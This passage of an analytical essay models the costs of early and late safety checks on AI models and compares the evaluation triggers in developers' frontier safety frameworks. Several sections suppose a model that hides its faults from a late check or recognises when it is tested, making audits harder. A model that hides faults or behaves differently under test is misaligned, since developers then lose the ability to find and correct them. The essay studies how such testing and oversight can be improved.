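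If an escape costs $500 million, the expected cost of the plan with both checks, in millions of dollars, is 2.1 + 0.2 × (0.2 + 4.8 + 60), or 15.1. The same calculation gives these results for the other plans.

| Plan | Expected cost if an escape costs $500 million | Expected cost if an escape costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $100 million | $4 million |
| Early check only | $60.1 million | $2.5 million |
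| Late check only | $23.6 million | $4.4 million |
| Both checks | $15.1 million | $3.6 million |

When an escape costs $500 million, the team should run both checks, or the late one if it can run only one. When an escape costs $20 million, the early check alone is best, and the late check alone is worse than doing nothing. Adding the late check to the early one is worthwhile when an escape costs more than about $31 million. An escape might reasonably cost less than that for some faults if the company can switch the model off within the hour, but it probably costs far more if the company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

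### What the repairs contribute

Of the $15.1 million, escapes account for $12 million, the checks for $2.1 million and repairs for $1 million. If a late repair cost no more than an early one, the total would fall 6 percent, to $14.2 million. The long argument over whether late repairs cost more therefore has little effect on this plan. It matters more when an escape costs $20 million, because equal repair costs would then reduce the total by a quarter.

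The early check is still valuable when escapes are catastrophic, mainly because it finds faults that the late check would miss. Adding it to the late check saves $8.6 million before its own cost. About $8 million of that comes from finding those faults, and about $0.6 million comes from repairing faults while repairs are cheap, which was Boehm's reason for checking early.

The formula also assumes that every repair works. Wagner makes the same assumption about software, where it is already doubtful. If 5 percent of late repairs only appeared to work, the expected cost would rise by $2.4 million, more than the team expects to spend on all its late repairs. When an escape is very expensive, the team should care more about whether a repair works than about what it costs.

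### Where to spend the next dollar

A team can usually run a few more tests at one stage and a few fewer at another, rather than either running a whole check or skipping it. It therefore needs to know what a little more effort would achieve at each stage.

Let *d*₁′ be the increase in the early detection rate from one more unit of early spending. When that spending finds a fault, the team pays *R*₁. Otherwise the late check would have found the fault with probability *d*₂, at a cost of *R*₂, or missed it, at a cost of *L*. The value of the extra unit is therefore:

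*p* · *d*₁′ · [*d*₂*R*₂ + (1 − *d*₂)*L* − *R*₁]

One more unit of late spending helps only if the model has the fault and the early check missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*₁). It then replaces some escapes with late repairs, so its value is:

*p* · (1 − *d*₁) · *d*₂′ · (*L* − *R*₂)

These two values are equal at the best division of a fixed budget. If they were not, the team could reduce the expected cost by moving money to the stage where it achieved more. This holds only if each check improves more slowly as spending on it grows and the team can adjust both budgets in small steps, so it doesn't apply to something like a human trial, which a team either runs or doesn't. It can also fail when the best division gives one check no money, as with the late check in the $20 million case.

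In the $500 million case, each additional percentage point of late detection is worth about $590,000 and each point of early detection about $215,000, but early detection may be much cheaper to improve. Suppose moving $100,000 from the late check to the early one raises early detection from 40 to 48 percent and lowers late detection from 80 to 79 percent. The expected cost then falls from $15.1 million to $13.9 million. If moving another $100,000 raises early detection only to 49 percent and lowers late detection to 77 percent, the expected cost rises to $14.7 million, so the team should stop after the first transfer.

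The two expressions also show that improving either check reduces the value of effort on the other. For example, a better early check leaves fewer faults for the late one to find. A team that improves one check should therefore reconsider how much effort it puts into the other.

### When two checks find the same faults

The example assumes that the late check finds 80 percent of faults whether or not the early check missed them. But two checks often miss the same faults, such as when a team runs the same automated audit at both stages. In the worst case, the early check finds only faults that the late check would have found anyway. Just as many faults then escape, and the early check saves money only on repairs.

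Alternatively, a late test may miss 20 percent of faults because the model has learned to hide them, and an early check may find exactly those. The table compares these possibilities when a missed fault costs $500 million and the late test alone finds 80 percent of faults.

| Relation between the checks | Expected cost of both | Net value of the early check |
|---|---|---|
| The early check finds only what the late one would find | $22.9 million | $0.7 million |
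| The checks miss faults independently | $15.1 million | $8.5 million |
| The early check finds everything the late one would miss | $3.3 million | $20.3 million |

The early check's value differs across the three rows even though its price and its 40 percent detection rate stay the same, so detection rate alone is a poor guide to value. An early check that found only 10 percent of faults, all of them ones the late check would miss, would be worth $9.9 million, which is more than the independent check in the middle row that finds 40 percent.

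Running the same check twice generally finds fewer faults than it would if the two runs were independent. Suppose a check finds 90 percent of easy faults and 10 percent of hard ones, and half of all faults are easy and half are hard. One run misses half the faults on average. Two runs would miss a quarter if they were independent, but they miss 41 percent because most of the faults left after the first run are hard ones. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that this happens whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different checks can find more faults than independence predicts if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other.

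Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway-signalling programs. Researchers had planted eight faults in each of two programs and trained computer science students either to read the code or to test how the program behaved. In the second program, 94 percent of testers missed a fault that 15 percent of code readers missed, while 81 percent of readers missed another fault that 28 percent of testers missed. From the experiment's results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readers would miss 25.3 percent of the faults in that program and two testers would miss 32.9 percent. A reader and a tester together would miss 17.9 percent, less than the 21.7 percent expected if their misses were independent. A reader and a tester were also the best pair for the first program, but did slightly worse than independence would predict.

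The experiment used students and only sixteen faults, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The mathematical result is more general. If a team has no reason to prefer running one check twice over running another twice, it should run one of each. For an AI developer, this favours pairing a late behavioural audit with an early inspection of training data or transcripts, because running the same audit on an earlier checkpoint would probably overlap more with the late one.

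### The cost of false alarms

Even a quick check can create a lot of work when repeated, because each use can raise a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags 2 percent of sound checkpoints and the team runs it on 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so false alarms may cluster, which would make the chance of at least one lower than 33 percent.

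On average, the 20 tests produce 0.4 false alarms for a sound model. If each false alarm stops training for two days, at the $250,000 a day from the earlier post-training example, the average loss is $200,000, twice the price of the early check. That loss would be a serious objection to a check worth $0.7 million, but not to one worth $8.5 million.

False alarms do more damage if staff begin to ignore the check. Suppose engineers investigate several false alarms and then start to dismiss half of the real ones. The effective detection rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, and the plan loses $4.3 million of value, far more than the interruptions cost. The team can reduce both costs by running a slightly better test after each alarm before deciding whether to stop training.

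### Which test to run first

A team that must run several tests at one stage can order them to keep the average cost as low as possible. If a product must pass every test and testing stops at the first failure, the team should divide the cost of each test by the probability that the product will fail it, then run the tests from the lowest ratio to the highest. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021), Mitten published this rule in 1960, and Boothroyd and Kadane reached it independently.

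Suppose test A costs $1,000 and has a 10 percent chance of failing the model, while test B costs $4,000 and has a 50 percent chance. Running A first costs $1,000 plus a 90 percent chance of paying for B, or $4,600 on average. Running B first costs $4,000 plus a 50 percent chance of paying for A, or $4,500. B should go first, even though it is more expensive, because its cost divided by its chance of failing the model is $8,000, compared with $10,000 for A.

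The proof compares two neighbouring tests, A and B, with costs *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ and failure probabilities *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ. Running A first has an expected cost of *c*ₐ + (1 − *q*ₐ)*c*ᵦ, and running B first has an expected cost of *c*ᵦ + (1 − *q*ᵦ)*c*ₐ. The first is smaller exactly when *c*ₐ/*q*ₐ is less than *c*ᵦ/*q*ᵦ. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order therefore produces the best sequence.

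The rule assumes that the tests are always accurate, that their failure probabilities are known and independent, and that the team can run them in any order. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the case without independence. Finding the best order is then NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds it. One algorithm guarantees an order that takes, on average, at most four times the minimum effort.

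Agnetis and colleagues show that a tight deadline is the only reason to run such tests at the same time, because running them one by one might make some unnecessary. They also give an example in which, under a deadline, always choosing the test with the lowest ratio works badly. In one version, a team has three tests and time for two rounds, with at most two tests in each. One test is free and has a 1 percent chance of failing the product, another costs 1 and has a 99 percent chance, and the third costs 100 and has a 1 percent chance. If the team runs only the free test in the first round, it will almost certainly have to pay for both of the others in the second, at an average cost of about 100. If it starts with the test that costs 1, the average cost is 2.

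For an AI developer, the largest difficulty with the rule is that testing rarely stops after a failure. Staff repair the model and test it again, and they may want the remaining results to see what else needs repair. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, extends the rule to manufactured items that a factory reworks after a failure, which is a little closer to AI development. A developer also can't test the near-final model before it exists. The rule is most useful for ordering checks that could each block the same decision, such as giving staff access to a model.

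### When to stop testing

Deciding when to stop testing is a separate problem from deciding the order of tests, because a team can always run one more. S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows published a solution for software in 1988, and a short statistical note, *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), works through it. In their model, testing costs *f* per day, fixing a bug before release saves *c* compared with fixing it afterwards, and testers find each remaining bug at a rate of *μ* per day. If they have found *k* bugs by day *t*, the number left is about *k*/(*e*^(*μt*) − 1). The next day of testing should therefore save about *c* × *μ* × *k*/(*e*^(*μt*) − 1), and the team should stop when this falls to *f*.

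In the note's example, a day of testing costs as much as finding five bugs saves, and testers find about 1.9 percent of the remaining bugs each day. The team should stop after 82 days, when it has found 989 bugs and about 261 remain. Another day would probably find about five more, which would only just cover its cost. The data came from a simulation with 1,250 bugs, so the estimate of how many remained was almost exactly right.

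A later paper by Dalal and Mallows, *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), includes lost business opportunities in the cost of testing and dissatisfied customers in the cost of release. The simple rule assumes that testers discover bugs independently and that fixing one doesn't create another, which the note describes as unrealistic. The full method allows for bugs that occur in clusters and for several kinds of bug with different costs. The American standards agency NIST found this version dauntingly complex to implement and was unsure whether it would save money in practice.

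The simple rule suits ordinary software bugs much better than catastrophic faults. Leaving 261 bugs is sensible if each costs a fifth as much as a day of testing, but not if one of them could cost $500 million. The rule also relies on having already found many bugs. If a safety team has found none, *k* is zero and the formula implies that the team should stop testing, even on the first day. Dalal and Mallows derived this form for systems with many bugs, so a team looking for one rare fault should not use it.

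A recent method for deciding when to stop testing neural networks has a similar weakness, because it can stop too soon. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping when the share of tests that find an error falls below the cost of a test divided by the value of finding an error. If a test costs $1 and finding an error is worth $20, testers stop when fewer than 5 percent of tests find one. On one image classifier, this rule found 79 percent of the 1,196 errors with 23.5 percent of the tests. Waiting for 50 tests in a row without an error found 90 percent of the errors with 32.9 percent of the tests. At the same prices, the extra errors were worth more than the extra tests cost.

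A likely reason is that Shen and colleagues estimated the current rate from only the last 20 tests, so a single unlucky stretch with no errors was enough to end the testing. Twenty tests are far too few for safety work. If an escape costs $500 million and a trial costs $1.84, as in the benchmark runs described earlier, another trial is worth running until its chance of preventing an escape falls below about 1 in 270 million, which is too low for any team to measure by counting failures.

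Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask how likely the next session is to produce a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet, which is a question a team has a better chance of answering. The classic Good-Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If testers run 1,000 sessions and see 12 kinds of failure exactly once, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 1.2 percent. When almost every failure repeats an earlier one, more testing of the same kind will probably find little that is new.

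A team that recalculates this figure every evening and stops as soon as it looks good will tend to stop when it looks good by chance. Li and colleagues' method corrects for this by giving an upper limit that holds, with a chosen level of confidence, however often the team looks. On records of real work by coding agents, this limit was lower, and so more useful, than one they got by adjusting the classic method for repeated looks.

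The guarantee requires test sessions that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and reviewers who can recognise failures. Reviewers can leave part of the labelling to an AI judge, provided people check some of its decisions. The limit applies to how often new failures occur, not how much harm they do. A 0.1 percent chance of an unseen failure may be acceptable if the failure would waste an hour of someone's time, but not if it might release a dangerous pathogen. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) proposes using more of a small testing budget on situations with serious consequences, such as payments and irreversible actions. It warns that a situation with few trials and no failures should be considered unexamined rather than safe.

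### More tests or better ones

Developers like cheap early checks partly because they can run so many of them, but research on drug discovery gives a reason for caution. Drug companies became vastly faster at screening chemicals in the laboratory, yet the cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, after adjusting for inflation. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) used a mathematical model to investigate how both could be true.

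In their model, every candidate drug has a score on a laboratory test and a true value in patients. The correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity, which is close to what fidelity means for an AI test. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the drugs perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means it is useless. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1, for example from 0.4 to 0.5, improved the choice of drugs more than screening ten times as many candidates. Sometimes an increase of that size could make up for a 100-fold difference in the number of candidates screened. Screening more candidates helped a great deal only when the correlation was already high.

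Several weak tests were a poor substitute for one good test. In one comparison, using a single test with a correlation of 0.9 meant screening 14 candidates for each good drug found. Using three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, meant screening 70, and a larger share of the selected drugs were bad. Adding a second test could make the selection worse if it agreed closely with the first but poorly with the results in patients.

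These results assume that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, that good drugs are rare, and that companies apply fixed pass marks. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often got similar results. The reason behind the results also applies to AI, but the numbers don't, because an AI developer has one model that may have a fault rather than a library of chemicals that may contain a cure. Suppose only half of a model's faults are visible in the early version, and an early check catches 80 percent of those, or 40 percent of all faults. Running the check a hundred times as often can't raise its detection rate above 50 percent. If better tools made 70 percent of the faults visible, the original number of tests would find 56 percent.

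Predictive validity is also hard to measure, and Scannell and Bosley describe most estimates as educated guesses. They suspect that managers favour volume because it is easy to count and report. A safety team may be tempted to favour volume too, since it knows exactly how many prompts it ran but can only estimate how well they represent real use.

### Where the numbers run out

Nobody knows the true values of *p* and *L* for most of the faults that worry AI developers. Software engineers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Wagner considered his full model impractical for companies because its inputs were so hard to measure. When he tested which inputs mattered most, he had to leave out the damage failures cause because he had too little data on it. In the $500 million example, that damage accounts for most of the expected cost.

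The team can often decide without a precise estimate of *p* by calculating the value at which a check starts to pay for itself. When the $2 million late check is added to the early one, that value is *y*/[(1 − *d*₁)*d*₂(*L* − *R*₂)].

| Cost of an escape | The late check pays if the probability of the fault is above |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 42% |
| $100 million | 4.6% |
| $500 million | 0.85% |
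| $10 billion | 0.04% |

If an escape would cost $500 million, staff should agree to run the check whether they put the chance of a fault at 5 percent or 30 percent. At $100 million, they would disagree about running it only if some of them thought the chance was below 4.6 percent. The calculation is less helpful if someone believes that an escape could cost trillions, because almost any check then appears worthwhile and the team has to compare checks with one another.

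Using averages causes a more serious error, because the hardest faults to find may also be the most harmful. Suppose 95 percent of possible faults are ordinary. Each costs $20 million if it escapes, and the late check finds 84 percent of them. The other 5 percent involve a model that hides its behaviour. Each of these costs $9.6 billion if it escapes, and the check finds only 4 percent of them. On average, the check finds 80 percent of faults and an escape costs about $500 million, as in the main example. If the team runs only the late check, the formula gives expected losses from escapes of $20 million using these averages, but $93 million when the two kinds are calculated separately. A team should therefore calculate the losses from each important kind of fault separately, even if some of the figures are guesses.

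The formula also assumes that a fault does no harm until it has passed the late check, but internal deployment often starts before that check. If a fault that the early check misses does $50 million of damage while staff are using the model, the early check's net value rises from $8.5 million to $11.7 million, because the late check cannot prevent that damage.

Finally, training the model until it passes the early check may make the late check less reliable. In the main example, the early check is worth having only if the late check still finds at least 66 percent of the faults that reach it. If the early testing and retraining reduce that rate from 80 to 60 percent, the expected cost of using both checks is $26.9 million, compared with $23.6 million for the late check alone.

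## Using cheap checks to decide when to run expensive ones

A full evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities can take a month of expert work, so a developer can't run one on every checkpoint. Several large developers have therefore planned to take a quick measurement often and run the full evaluation only when that measurement crosses a set level or a set date arrives. The measurement or date that calls for a full evaluation is a trigger.

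A check that triggers a full evaluation only has to show that the model has changed enough since the last one for the old results to be out of date. This is easier than showing that the model is dangerous, so a crude measure of general ability may be good enough, even though such measures are poor at forecasting any particular ability.

### What a trigger has to do

Missing a dangerous model is usually worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm leads the team to run a full evaluation it didn't need, but after a miss the team skips the full evaluation, even if it would have caught the danger.

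Suppose a team applies a trigger to 20 checkpoints, and each full evaluation costs $500,000. The trigger fires for 90 percent of dangerous models and the full evaluation detects 80 percent of those, so together they catch 72 percent. Making the trigger sensitive enough to fire for 99 percent of dangerous models raises the combined rate to 79 percent, but it also raises the share of harmless checkpoints that set it off from 10 to 30 percent. If the model is harmless, the team runs four more unnecessary evaluations, which cost $2 million. Using the earlier cost calculation's 20 percent chance of a fault and $500 million cost of missing one, the better detection is worth about $7 million.

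The trigger also has to fire while the model is still well below the dangerous level, so that the team has time to finish the full evaluation and put safeguards in place. Suppose an ability grows by a factor of *g* each month, the team checks it every *a* months, and the evaluation and safeguards take *b* months. The ability can then grow by a factor of *g*^(*a* + *b*) between the last check that didn't set off the trigger and the day the safeguards are ready, so the dangerous level must be at least that many times the trigger level.

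With growth of 40 percent a month, monthly checks and a three-month delay after the trigger fires, the margin is 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. Checking every week reduces it only to about 3, because the three-month delay remains. Faster growth has a much larger effect. If one month brings as much growth as two months used to, the margin for monthly checks rises to almost 15.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

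Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 until February 2026, is a detailed example of the two-step design. It required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon.

The first step was a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold, as measured with automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months of improvements had accumulated in fine-tuning and in methods for getting more out of a model, such as better prompts and tools. The executive responsible for the policy could also order a full assessment when neither condition was met. Otherwise, the policy required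 no further testing.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in how well the developer uses it. Under Anthropic's definition, if a new pretrained model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with *K* times the training computation, its effective compute is *K* times as high. For example, if each doubling of computation used to cut the error rate by a tenth, a model with 19 percent fewer errors is two doublings ahead, so its effective compute is four times as high. The developer might have used four times as many chips, or twice as many with a training method twice as efficient. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using a mix of data from subjects such as coding and science, but called the best way to do so an open research question.

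Effective compute describes a pretrained model, so it misses improvements the developer makes afterwards. Anthropic had no good measure of those improvements and used calendar time instead. It roughly estimates elsewhere in the policy that from 2018 to 2024, computation for frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements after pretraining contributed a factor of 3. At those rates, computation and algorithms together would produce a fourfold rise in effective compute in six to seven months, so that trigger and the six-month calendar trigger would each have fired about twice a year. Six months of post-training would have been worth a factor of only 1.7, which makes the calendar trigger look cautious. But the 1.7 is an average, and one new technique could add much more in a few months.

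When a trigger fired, Anthropic had to map the likely routes to catastrophe, test whether the model had the necessary skills, try to get the best possible performance from a version without safety training, and forecast how much the results would improve before the next full assessment. It aimed to finish within about a month. If it couldn't show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would act as though the model had reached it and apply stronger safeguards.

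A model in training can gain a lot of effective compute during a month-long assessment. In a 100-day run at a steady pace that ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, the new model matches the old one after about 6 days and reaches the fourfold trigger on day 25. When the assessment finishes on day 55, the model in training has 8.8 times the old model's effective compute, more than twice as much as the checkpoint the team assessed. The forecast has to account for that difference. Anthropic could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase when a model was only just below a threshold.

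### The margin Anthropic could not measure

The original 2023 policy had a shorter interval and an explicit margin. It required Anthropic to run full evaluations every three months, and to design them so that a model that passed was at least a factor of six in scale below the dangerous level. Setting a trigger for full evaluations requires comparing this margin with how much a model can grow between tests. If tests were run after every fourfold increase in scale, a sixfold margin would leave a factor of 1.5 to spare at the next test.

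Anthropic kept neither number. It found that the three-month schedule led teams to run evaluations often rather than thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months in October 2024. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that the tests in one subject were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests left out basic ways of improving a model's answers, such as letting it reason before answering.

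The three days matter least, because effective compute would rise by only 3 percent in that time even if it grew 35-fold a year. The missing margin is more serious, because a fixed interval is safe only if the team knows how far the model is from danger when the interval starts. Anthropic said it replaced the sixfold rule with informal forecasts because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. That was honest, but it left the team to guess the margin.

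### Reports instead of a number

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Version 3.4 has no fourfold rule. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

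Some models require a separate analysis between regular reports. Anthropic must produce one when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it has 30 days from when it decides that the model is significantly riskier, so a slow decision delays the analysis however dangerous the model is. The policy has one firmer rule for the regular reports, which must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. How staff use a model is much easier to establish than what the model could do.

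Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy was competition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid.

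The new reports explain much more than a preliminary test score could, and outside reviewers can dispute them. Almost immediately, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. But under the old policy, anyone who knew a model's effective compute could tell whether Anthropic owed a full assessment. That now depends on what Anthropic considers significant, so outsiders can no longer predict it.

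In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any frontier laboratory to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects laboratories to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed a threshold, even if it is technically below it. He would still prefer laboratories to honour the thresholds they set, even when a model that crosses one seems harmless.

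### Other developers' schedules

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical intervals for testing and later dropped them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version set no interval and described two kinds of test. Automated evaluations, which need few enough resources to run often, indicate whether a model may have reached a dangerous capability. "Deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, then check the result.

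Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version promised regular evaluations without specifying an interval. These early-warning evaluations have an alert threshold that should trigger if a model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round. The company said it might test more often or move the threshold if faster progress made the safety margin too small. This is sensible, but outsiders can't check the margin without knowing the interval between evaluations.

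Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft runs benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, on a schedule and treats the results as leading indicators of dangerous abilities. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice is more flexible. It asks developers to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, for example by time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access.

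| Framework | Trigger | Stated interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute, or accumulated post-training | Six months for post-training | Full assessment in about a month |
| Anthropic 3.4 | A model judged significantly more capable or riskier | Risk report every three to six months | Published analysis of that model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automated tests reach a preset level | None | Deeper investigation |
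| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Early-warning tests reach an alert threshold | None beyond "regularly" | Expert assessment and a response plan |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Leading indicators show frontier ability | During and after pretraining, before release, then at least every six months | Deeper capability assessment |
| EU code, July 2025 | Points the developer defines | Set by the developer | Lighter evaluations, with a full assessment before release |

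Low-cost tests may be enough for a developer well behind the frontier. If its model scores clearly below another company's on general benchmarks, and that company has already shown by thorough testing that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the weaker model probably lacks it too. The comparison is less reliable if the weaker model had special training in a risky subject. It also doesn't cover behaviour, since a weaker model can easily be less honest than a stronger one.

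*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rates twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had stated a capability level at which they would pause development. A trigger for further testing can work on time and still achieve little if nobody has decided what a bad result would stop. The rating covers only what companies wrote down, and a company may test more carefully than its framework requires.

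### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested a trigger that all frontier developers could share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued for comparing models by perplexity and published OpenAI's measurements as a first step. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's log-perplexity figures. The last column of the table converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI used natural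 logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in the score have accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range of scores and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models in that range to recognise tests more often and to be harder to audit. So before anyone uses such models, he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate them and how to attack the safety arguments for them.

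He also proposes a limit that developers would not cross until they had met a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading models' written reasoning. This is stricter than Anthropic's fourfold rule, which allowed training to continue during the assessment. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed similar shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold, starting with evidence that people can monitor the model. Perplexity would be one of several measures used to set the thresholds. OpenAI did not specify the exact level or what would count as passing.

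Perplexity has several advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it throughout pretraining with almost no extra computation. Unlike a limit based only on computing power, it also reflects better algorithms. And it doesn't depend on a short list of questions that a strong model can answer perfectly.

Log-perplexity, the average loss per token, is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.77 and the second 0.59, so only the second appears to have passed OpenAI's next range. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters instead would fix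 this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, which could not be in any of the models' training data.

The larger problem is that perplexity can miss gains from post-training. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, almost entirely through post-training and the move to models that reason before answering. A perplexity trigger would not have prompted the expensive tests for most of that period.

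Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this gap for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability still rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies, the trigger would miss about half of all progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to them, and the share could grow if a limit on perplexity pushed companies to put more effort into post-training.

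Zach Stein-Perlman replies to Davidmanheim that a developer could probably raise a model's perplexity on purpose while barely affecting the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Both consider a limit on pretraining alone insufficient. Perplexity seems well worth using as a trigger for more testing if developers pair it with a second trigger for post-training, as Anthropic did with its six-month rule. The case for using it as the main limit on development is much weaker.

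### When a trigger stays silent

A trigger based on test scores stops working when models get nearly everything right. If the last model scored 97 out of 100 and the new one scores 99, the new model might be slightly better or vastly better. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had reached this point by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

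Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This cheap test worked until models could pass it, after which the company had to judge directly whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on such judgements alone, it had already committed, when it launched Opus 4.5, to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. This was the right response, because when a cheap test can no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, the team should treat it as triggered and run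 the expensive one.

A sudden jump in ability is harder to guard against. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as one of its limitations that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Shorter intervals between tests help only if the precursors that Barnett and Thiergart describe appear before the dangerous ability does.

Some triggers also depend on evidence that arrives late. For example, Anthropic reaches one of its current thresholds if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. According to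 Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed.

On 10 November, almost four months after the date METR had examined, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A week earlier, it had disclosed that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. Zinner explains that this is likely with this kind of evidence because the research that causes faster progress is already finished by the time benchmarks show it.

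Anthropic had also revised this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date METR examined. Under the new wording, the company would not have crossed it if AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found that difficult to put into practice. The revision may well be an improvement, but a threshold is less useful as a commitment if a company changes it when close to crossing it.

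If a forecast can set off the trigger, the delay is shorter because the company can act without waiting for benchmark results. Outsiders then need to see the forecast, because it is the evidence for acting. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic also doesn't say in its filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.
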